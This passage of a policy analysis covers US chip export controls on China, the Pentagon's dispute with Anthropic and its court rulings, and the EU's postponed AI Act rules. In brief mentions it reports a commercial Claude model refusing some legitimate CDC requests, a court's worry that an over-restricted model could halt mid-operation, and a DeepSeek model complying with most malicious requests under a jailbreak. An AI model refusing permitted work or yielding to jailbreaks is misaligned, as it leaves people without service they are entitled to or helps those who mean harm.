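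Controls on chipmaking machines may matter more in the long run, because a machine can produce chips for years. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government does not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories can still get some older machines. In 2023 SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, used older equipment to make a Huawei phone processor that was more advanced than the controls were supposed to allow. In December 2024 BIS restricted more machines and the fast memory that AI chips need. It also added 140 companies and other organisations to its list of restricted buyers, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*.

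### How some chips went back on sale

| Date | American action |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS bars chips at the level of the A100 and above |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the ban to the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts fast memory and more chipmaking machines |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing, with limits on computing power for most countries |
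| April 2025 | BIS blocks sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | BIS allows H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to H200 sales in return for 25 per cent |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips to Chinese companies and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

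The H200 decision relaxed the controls the most, because that chip has more than six times the processing power of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit. Sellers must show that exports won't delay American orders, and an American laboratory must test samples before shipment. For any given chip, sellers may ship China at most half the number they ship to customers in the United States.

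The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026) reports that BIS had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms by May 2026, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But by November an estimated 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not yet let them in. Nvidia stopped shipping chips of that generation to China the same month, after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

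The United States has also relaxed export controls in return for concessions. In November 2025, BIS suspended a rule covering companies owned by restricted Chinese firms, and China suspended new controls on exports that American manufacturers need. US labs can't rely on their lead, because the next trade agreement might shrink it.

### Two theories about speed

In an early 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the main argument for the view that export controls allow more caution. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, but the more it speeds up, the less time it has to be careful. Controls widen its lead without using up that time. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making its systems safe, whereas neither country would dare to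 stop if they were level.

The argument that export controls give American labs time for safety work holds only if the controls slow Chinese labs and the American labs use part of their lead for safety. The second condition is harder to meet, because OpenAI would still be competing with Anthropic and Google however far ahead of DeepSeek it was. Amodei answered that one law can bind every American lab, whereas no authority can bind both the United States and China. But Congress has not passed such a law, and the Trump administration tried throughout 2025 to remove the states' versions.

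Critics of the controls expect them to speed up the AI race. A ban on the best chips is a sign to Chinese leaders that Washington means to keep China behind, which gives them a reason to pay for domestic chips and to reward labs that need fewer chips. The controls may also push the Americans to move faster. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but called that almost irrelevant because the critical period would fall between 2026 and 2030. Someone who believes the lead is temporary and the next few years will be decisive has a strong reason to use the lead before it disappears.

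The two theories are compatible. Controls could slow Chinese labs until 2030, help Chinese chipmakers after that, and make American officials impatient in the meantime.

### How far Huawei is behind Nvidia

The most detailed comparison is in Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, multiplied the performance of each company's planned chips by the number it might produce. For Huawei, he used a median case, based on the highest public estimates for 2025, and a high case with twice as many chips.

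| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 2% |

Huawei's share falls even as its output grows, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. In the median case, it drops to 1 per cent by 2027. McGuire supports strict controls, but his assumptions mostly favour Huawei. The main weakness is the reliance on company roadmaps from 2025, which may not match what factories later produced.

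CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* seems to suggest the opposite, citing a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that domestic suppliers would have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. Both estimates can be right, since Chinese suppliers such as Huawei can win half of a market that the controls have made much smaller. Chinese labs would then depend less on foreign chips but still be short of compute.

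China's push for chip independence began before the export controls. In 2014, Beijing adopted a national plan to lead the world in chips by 2030. The controls probably helped by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who could no longer buy the best foreign products. Beijing has since told companies that build or expand chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers.

China still depends heavily on American chip designs. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon provided 96 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to Stanford figures in American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*. Epoch AI's figures suggest that China has about a tenth of the world's capacity. If so, more than half of Chinese AI compute must run on American-designed chips.

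### Smuggled and rented chips

Some of those chips reached China illegally. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Amodei told Schneider he expected smugglers to obtain tens of thousands of chips but not a million, because a purchase that size would cost tens of billions of dollars and be hard to hide.

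Renting chips abroad was easier and usually legal. A Chinese company could use the internet to train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, so no chip had to enter China. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reportedly supplied $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to data centres in Southeast Asia that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent used. That is about three times what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in its latest quarter. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot may therefore have built Kimi K3 with chips that the controls cover, which weakens the claim that the model proved the controls useless.

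BIS restricted renting in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP. In H200s, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek used 2,048 chips of similar processing power to train V3, so a company within the limit could not match even that cluster. BIS counts data centres that work as one system together, which makes it harder to split a large order. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American-headquartered companies can avoid this requirement by accepting reporting duties.

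The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule (BIS, 2026). McGuire told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted publishing the rule.

Nvidia may have found another gap in the export controls with the RTX Pro 5500, an office workstation chip, which it released in September 2026. The chip could also run AI but may fall outside the limits. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly ordered up to 3 million units.

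Chinese developers say they are short of compute. DeepSeek has repeatedly called it its biggest constraint, most recently, according to McGuire, in a December 2025 technical paper. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These companies have a motive to complain, since they want the American and Chinese governments to let them buy more chips. But their orders for millions of workstation chips and their use of data centres abroad suggest that the complaints are sincere.

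### The dispute over distillation

Distillation weakens the controls, since it lets a lab benefit from compute it can't buy. A former ByteDance researcher called it a shortcut that spares Chinese labs from building their own training data. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, have joined Anthropic in condemning the practice.

Nobody disputes that distillation works, but the companies disagree about who did it and how much it helped. When OpenAI's allegations against DeepSeek first circulated in early 2025, Amodei told Schneider that he hadn't examined the evidence and couldn't say whether they were accurate. Distillation breaks the labs' terms of service, but it is unclear whether it is also illegal, and Anthropic has asked Congress to make clear that it is.

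Distillation could slow American labs as well as speed up Chinese ones. A lab that expects others to copy a new model gets less benefit from being first, and it must spend staff time watching for fake accounts. Anthropic has also given up customers. Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the company no longer served majority Chinese-owned businesses, wherever they were based.

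### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic made its fullest case for export controls in *2028* (2026), published on 14 May while Trump was visiting China. The paper describes two possible worlds in 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies.

In the first scenario, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, limited chip renting, further restricted chipmaking machines and made distillation harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China gets the equivalent of a 2028 American model in 2029 or 2030, and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States has left these gaps open or sold China more chips. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains the advantage by putting them to use faster in its economy and armed forces.

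Anthropic argues that a close race would make labs release models sooner and with less testing, and would make governments afraid to regulate. It also doubts that Chinese labs would be careful if they took the lead. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. In a government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

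The company doesn't explain how it reached 12 to 24 months, but a rough calculation gives a similar answer. It cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Scott Alexander valued a tenfold advantage at one to two years. On that basis:

(log 11 ÷ log 10) × 12 to 24 months ≈ 12 to 25 months

Alexander thought the United States already had about ten times as much compute as China, but Chinese models trailed by an average of only seven months up to the end of 2025. Anthropic would attribute the shorter-than-expected lead to smuggling, renting and distillation. If so, closing those routes should lengthen the lead. But a compute advantage may also produce a shorter lead than Alexander supposed, in which case the lead would stay well short of two years even with perfect enforcement.

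Chinese labs might make up part of the difference in compute with more efficient methods. Anthropic argues that finding such methods requires many experiments, which also take compute, so the side with more compute should find more of them. This is plausible, though a lab that is behind can skip many of those experiments by reading published research.

The paper is less clear about how Americans would use the lead. Anthropic writes that the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and help in safety talks with Beijing. Unlike Amodei, who had set aside six months for safety work, the paper does not set aside any of the lead for it. It also calls 2026 a likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI, which sounds more like a reason to hurry than to slow down.

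### Objections and commercial interests

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged President Trump to keep controls loose and allow some chip sales directly to China. Huang argued that American companies help to hold back Chinese rivals by competing with them abroad. If Nvidia leaves the market, Huawei gets Nvidia's customers, their money and their help in improving Huawei's software. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites experts who say that American pressure could speed up China's move to domestic chips.

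Huang's argument is strongest over the long term. For the next few years, Huawei can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's, however high demand is, because it lacks the chipmaking machines and memory. McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale would help Chinese labs now but might not slow Huawei later.

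Beijing can also retaliate. In October 2025 it tightened its export controls on rare earths and other materials for advanced manufacturing. Anthropic's first scenario barely accounts for such a response.

All the companies in this debate have money at stake, as does the US government, which takes a share of licensed sales. Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue from China before the controls. The controls also help Nvidia, because they stop Huawei from using TSMC's better factories to compete with it. Huang resigned in November 2026 during the controversy over Megaspeed, then returned the same month, reportedly in part because of pressure from the administration. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and needs the chips that Nvidia might otherwise sell to those labs.

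### Whether the controls changed anyone's pace

The controls clearly led Chinese labs to rent chips abroad, adapt models to Huawei's hardware and look for ways to train with less computing power. The controls probably also delayed their models, but a shortage of money could explain part of the delay. McGuire puts American cloud companies' spending on data centres at seven times that of their Chinese rivals. He blames the chip shortage for the difference, whereas Anthropic says that Chinese labs also lack revenue and capital.

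If access to chips is the main constraint on Chinese labs, the restrictions on renting should widen the gap between American and Chinese models during 2027, as Chinese labs lose their data centres in Southeast Asia. But American labs are also strengthening their defences against distillation, which will make the cause of any widening harder to identify.

The controls may have sped up American labs slightly by leaving them more chips. In McGuire's scenario, 3 million H200s would be about 9 per cent of the computing power Nvidia produced in 2026. If factories could make the same amount of computing power for other customers instead, those customers would have about 10 per cent more, which is roughly how much chip sales grow in five weeks.

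A different export control slowed an American lab. In June 2026, after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the administration reportedly found possible ways around the models' safeguards. It ordered the company to cut off access to them for every foreign national, including its own employees. The order rested on national security grounds and required no new law. Anthropic said it would disable the models for all users. The Commerce Department lifted the order a few weeks later, after Anthropic promised to report malicious activity and to work with officials on future releases.

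### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted exports. They include large models, AI agents and some designs for AI and memory chips, according to the Congressional Research Service. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also covers computing clusters and the deployment of restricted models overseas.

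The exemptions are broad. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and future open-source exports would go through simpler licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

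The draft would therefore have little effect on a lab that sells access from servers in China. A lab might need permission to install an unpublished model in a foreign customer's data centre, or to move one abroad to use better chips. Moving a model for that reason could subject the lab to both US restrictions on access to the chips and China's proposed controls on exporting the model.

Selling a company to foreigners is already difficult. In April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based maker of AI agents with a Chinese-founded parent company. Founders who can't count on a foreign buyer may find it harder to raise money, which would slow some young companies. Simpler licensing could also encourage labs to publish their models. According to Anthropic, several labs are starting to keep their best models private.

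Biden's AI Diffusion Rule had contained a similar control, which required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted open ones. BIS revoked it in November 2026, a month after China published its draft.

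## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Trump administration has removed government limits on AI labs, and in early 2026 it also tried to make Anthropic drop its own limits on military use. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow every lawful military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused to permit two uses, and the department excluded the company from its supply chain. The two sides were still in court in late November.

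### What Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By August 2025 Anthropic had a top-secret clearance, special models for national security work and a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

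Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited two military uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions, which existed only in the contract.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them. According to ChinaTechNews's *US AI arms race* (2026), the New York Times reported that 25 pages of restrictions eventually shrank to the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

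Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop the department, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request".

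### The argument on each side

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different reason for each limit. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude only lawfully would not prevent this.

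He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought today's models made too many mistakes to control them, though he accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. Anthropic had offered to help make the technology more reliable, but the department had not taken up the offer. He also stressed that the company backed the military in other ways, including by supporting chip controls.

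The government's main argument was that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the armed forces fight. Congress and the courts already set limits on the military. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting "veto power" over its operations. His under secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December 2025 to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, the government's worry is reasonable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval.

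Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the exchange a misunderstanding. Amodei told the department that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and he denied that the company wanted any part in operational decisions.

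Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, made a more general version of the government's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argued that a supplier creates dangerous uncertainty if it keeps control over some lawful uses of a product the military depends on.

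### Two legal tools

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government direct private production for national defence. For example, officials can assign orders the "DX" priority rating that a congressional commission wanted for AI equipment. It is less clear that they could use the act to rewrite a lab's terms of use, and Hegseth never carried out his threat to do so.

He did use the other tool, the supply-chain designation, which allows the government to exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He relied on two laws:

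- **Section 3252**, which Congress passed in its original form in 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.
- **The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018** is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product in order to deny its use.

Amodei said that no American company had received the label before. Former CIA director Michael Hayden and other former officials objected that the label was meant to keep out companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow (Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)).

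Amodei also called Hegseth's two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The two beliefs are compatible, because a military can depend on a product and still distrust its maker. But the threatened actions conflicted, since one would have removed Claude from military systems and the other would have kept it there.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for departments that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. Neither law gave him the power to restrict contractors' business outside defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael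 emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### How two courts reached different results

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under the 2018 law. Judge Lin, in San Francisco, heard the rest of the case. She temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

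Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and Michael had written in the memo justifying the designation that the risk grew as Anthropic became more hostile in the press. Lin also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk, and that the government should have given it a chance to respond before designating it. But she agreed that the department could choose another supplier.

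The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law as requiring no bad motive, because it concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He concluded that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on AI. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

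Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" meant deliberate, deceptive interference, whereas Anthropic had openly enforced terms the government disliked. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts also looked at different versions of the model. Lin considered the one already in use. Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read the military's prompts, and the government had backed away from Michael's suggestion of a hidden "backdoor". Katsas focused on future versions, which the military will need. Anthropic decides how to train them, so it could build in its own values. He worried that an overly restricted model might stop working in the middle of an operation.

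That is the government's best technical argument. A milder form of the problem had already occurred in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The department tests each new model before using it, but no tests can cover every situation in a war. However, the same is true of models from any lab, and the government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason for singling Anthropic out was distrust of the company.

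### The order to remove Claude from weapons software

Lin's temporary order in March did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The military therefore continued to remove Claude while the cases went on. The Pentagon's chief information officer had told commanders in March to complete the removal within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

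In mid-July the Air Force extended the removal of Anthropic products to weapons. It told several of the largest defence contractors to remove them from software in weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing Pentagon business. The Air Force Research Laboratory gave its contractors the same deadline, almost a month before the department-wide target (Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026)).

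About a month later, officials told the contractors that they did not have to remove the products immediately, but left open the possibility of reinstating the order, depending on the litigation. The D.C. Circuit's ruling in September made reinstatement easier.

The Pentagon did not reverse its decision to end its own use of Claude. According to the South Korean news site iNews24, the BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, but later than planned because it was part of so many systems. These included Maven, a Palantir platform that sorts and analyses intelligence.

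Even then, the government did not give up Anthropic's technology completely. In April, the company had announced Mythos, a model especially good at finding weaknesses in software. The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, got permission to test it on American military networks and to look for weaknesses in foreign ones, including China's.

In June, Trump extended the policy behind the dispute to other companies. He ordered agencies to end contracts with any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI, and allowed limited waivers for urgent needs (Breaking Defense, 2026). His memorandum did not name Anthropic.

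### Where the dispute stands

| Government action | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Not carried out |
| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Designation under section 3252 | Struck down by Judge Lin |
| Designation under the 2018 law | In force after the D.C. Circuit's ruling |
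| Trump's June memorandum on AI contracts | Applies to all companies |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

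### What rival labs did

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Trump banned Anthropic. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He later apologised for the tone (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Generals and investors also began calling small defence AI companies, as Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*.

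Some employees of rivals OpenAI and Google signed a brief supporting Anthropic, acting in a personal capacity, according to the court records in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Four technology trade associations also filed in support of the company. Rival labs could gain from Anthropic's exclusion, but many people in the industry feared the precedent.

### What military contracts are worth

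The Pentagon agreement itself was a weak incentive. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than Anthropic spent on compute in two days in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic says it gave up more, "several hundred million dollars", by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The threat to Anthropic's other business was much larger. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company, worried about the government's actions, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 if the full restrictions stood. Even $2 billion would be twenty times the Pentagon agreement's maximum annual value.

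Anthropic was asking a court to stop the damage, so it had a reason to stress it, and Lin's March order limited the actual losses. Refusing also helped Anthropic commercially, because consumer downloads of Claude rose sharply. Still, for a lab that sells mainly to businesses, losing customers who also work for the government is a bigger threat than losing a military contract.

### Whether the dispute changed the pace of development

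The dispute did not visibly slow Anthropic. The company announced Mythos less than six weeks after Trump's ban, and METR's study found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Hegseth's ban on contractors could have done more harm if it had survived. A loss of $3 billion in revenue, for example, would equal about four weeks of Anthropic's recent spending on compute. The government would then have slowed one of the country's leading labs while calling American leadership in AI a national priority.

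There is little sign that the dispute sped up development at Anthropic's rivals either. They gained military users, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September officials were describing early use of frontier models tuned for the armed forces. But adapting an existing model does not produce a more capable successor. OpenAI, Google and xAI were already competing for a much larger commercial market.

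The dispute had a more direct effect on what labs can safely refuse. The two limits covered how finished models are used, but Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was also a reason to wait until the technology worked better. If refusing puts billions of dollars at risk, other labs may release models for dangerous uses sooner, or never set such limits. The evidence for this is mostly that employees and trade associations fear it, and Anthropic itself did not drop its limits.

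Rivalry with China also explains less of the dispute than the national security language might suggest. Michael's memo focused on control of the technology during military operations, and Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Competition with other states mattered more to the decision to keep testing Mythos. A former senior official told the New York Times that giving it up would be like "unilateral disarmament".

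## Europe's postponed rules and its plans for its own computing

The European Union has no frontier AI lab and relies on American companies for most of its cloud computing. In June 2026, the US government briefly ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, which showed Europeans how exposed they were. The EU has responded to the rivalry between the United States and China by postponing some of its AI rules and planning seven large data centres.

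### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI, which can seriously affect people's lives. High-risk uses include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. AI that performs a safety function in a product such as a medical device can also count. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has to check its training data for bias, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and show that the software meets the requirements before selling it.

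Other duties apply to general-purpose models, which include all frontier models. Since August 2025, labs have had to document new models, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These rules cover any lab that offers a model in the EU, wherever the lab is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

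The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most powerful group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used almost seven times that amount and Kimi K2 Thinking less than half of it, though the two models' scores were close. The stricter duties can therefore apply to an American model but not to a similar Chinese one, unless the European Commission, the EU's executive, adds the Chinese model to the group.

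### What the EU postponed and what it kept

A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The legal text is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
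| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" apps | None | 2 December 2026 |

The delay may matter beyond December 2027. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before that deadline can generally keep selling it afterward without meeting the new requirements, provided it does not significantly change the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline.

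The EU also added a ban on nudification apps, which make realistic nude or sexual images of real people without their consent, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. A lab with an ordinary image generator can break the rule if people can predictably and repeatedly make such images with it and the lab has no reasonable safeguards. The ban applies to releasing and using a system, but labs remain free to develop the underlying ability.

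The most important decision for frontier labs was to leave the duties on general-purpose models in place, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. Lawmakers widened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The office now also has sole authority over most applications that a lab's sister companies build on the lab's models.

### Why the EU delayed

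The European Parliament and Council say they delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, which would have made the rules much more expensive to follow. A standard turns a general requirement, such as adequate accuracy, into something a company can measure. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason for the delay and reports that work on the standards is continuing.

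This official account hardly mentions competitiveness. The word appears in only one of the regulation's 47 introductory paragraphs, which is about companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product safety laws. None of the paragraphs mentions the United States, China or a race.

*How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, Bego's (2026) study for the London research institute Chatham House, attributes the delay to governments' worries about holding back potential European AI champions. The rest of the Omnibus partly supports this explanation. Lawmakers also weakened a duty to train staff in AI and extended concessions for small businesses to somewhat larger ones, changes that late standards can't explain.

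American pressure is another possible cause of the delay, since the Trump administration threatened tariffs on the EU and Britain unless they relaxed their rules on American technology companies. But the delay was a poor way to satisfy the administration, because the rules aimed most directly at American labs stayed in force.

The EU seems to have had both practical and competitive reasons for postponing the rules. It was mostly concerned about companies that build AI into products or use it at work, whereas the American push for deregulation also targeted rules on frontier models. The delay should therefore help AI adoption more than frontier development.

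### The seven gigafactories

On 30 July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", large data centres for training and running AI. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. Europe makes few of the components, and Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, notes that the chips would still be American.

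The EU's plan for seven AI gigafactories is worth about €30 billion. The European Commission offered €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract the other €20 billion from investors, according to *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Governments would act as an "anchor customer" by promising to buy computing time, rather than only giving grants, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). This guaranteed income can make it easier for builders to borrow.

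Most of that income is not yet guaranteed. Open Future puts the firm EU commitment at about €1 billion, which member states should match. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that a dispute between governments over that budget was holding up the plan.

In October the Commission moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December because it had received none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often bid at the last moment, so this is weak evidence of a lack of interest, but it does suggest that some needed more time.

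The EU expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and to have the sites running within 18 months, which would be the second half of 2028. That may be too late. In late November 2026, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

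### Europe's plans and American spending

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November that Europe would need at least €500 billion to achieve technological sovereignty, as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports. She promised a financing proposal at their next meeting.

Bego cites a projection that the largest American cloud and technology companies would spend up to $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, after at least $300 billion in 2025. At about $1.10 to the euro, they would take this long to spend the European sums:

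| European plan | Amount | Equivalent American spending |
|---|---|---|
| Firm EU money for gigafactories | €1 billion | 14 hours |
| All public money for gigafactories | €10 billion | 6 days |
| Public and private money for gigafactories | €30 billion | 17 days |
| Von der Leyen's estimate for technological sovereignty | At least €500 billion | 9 months |

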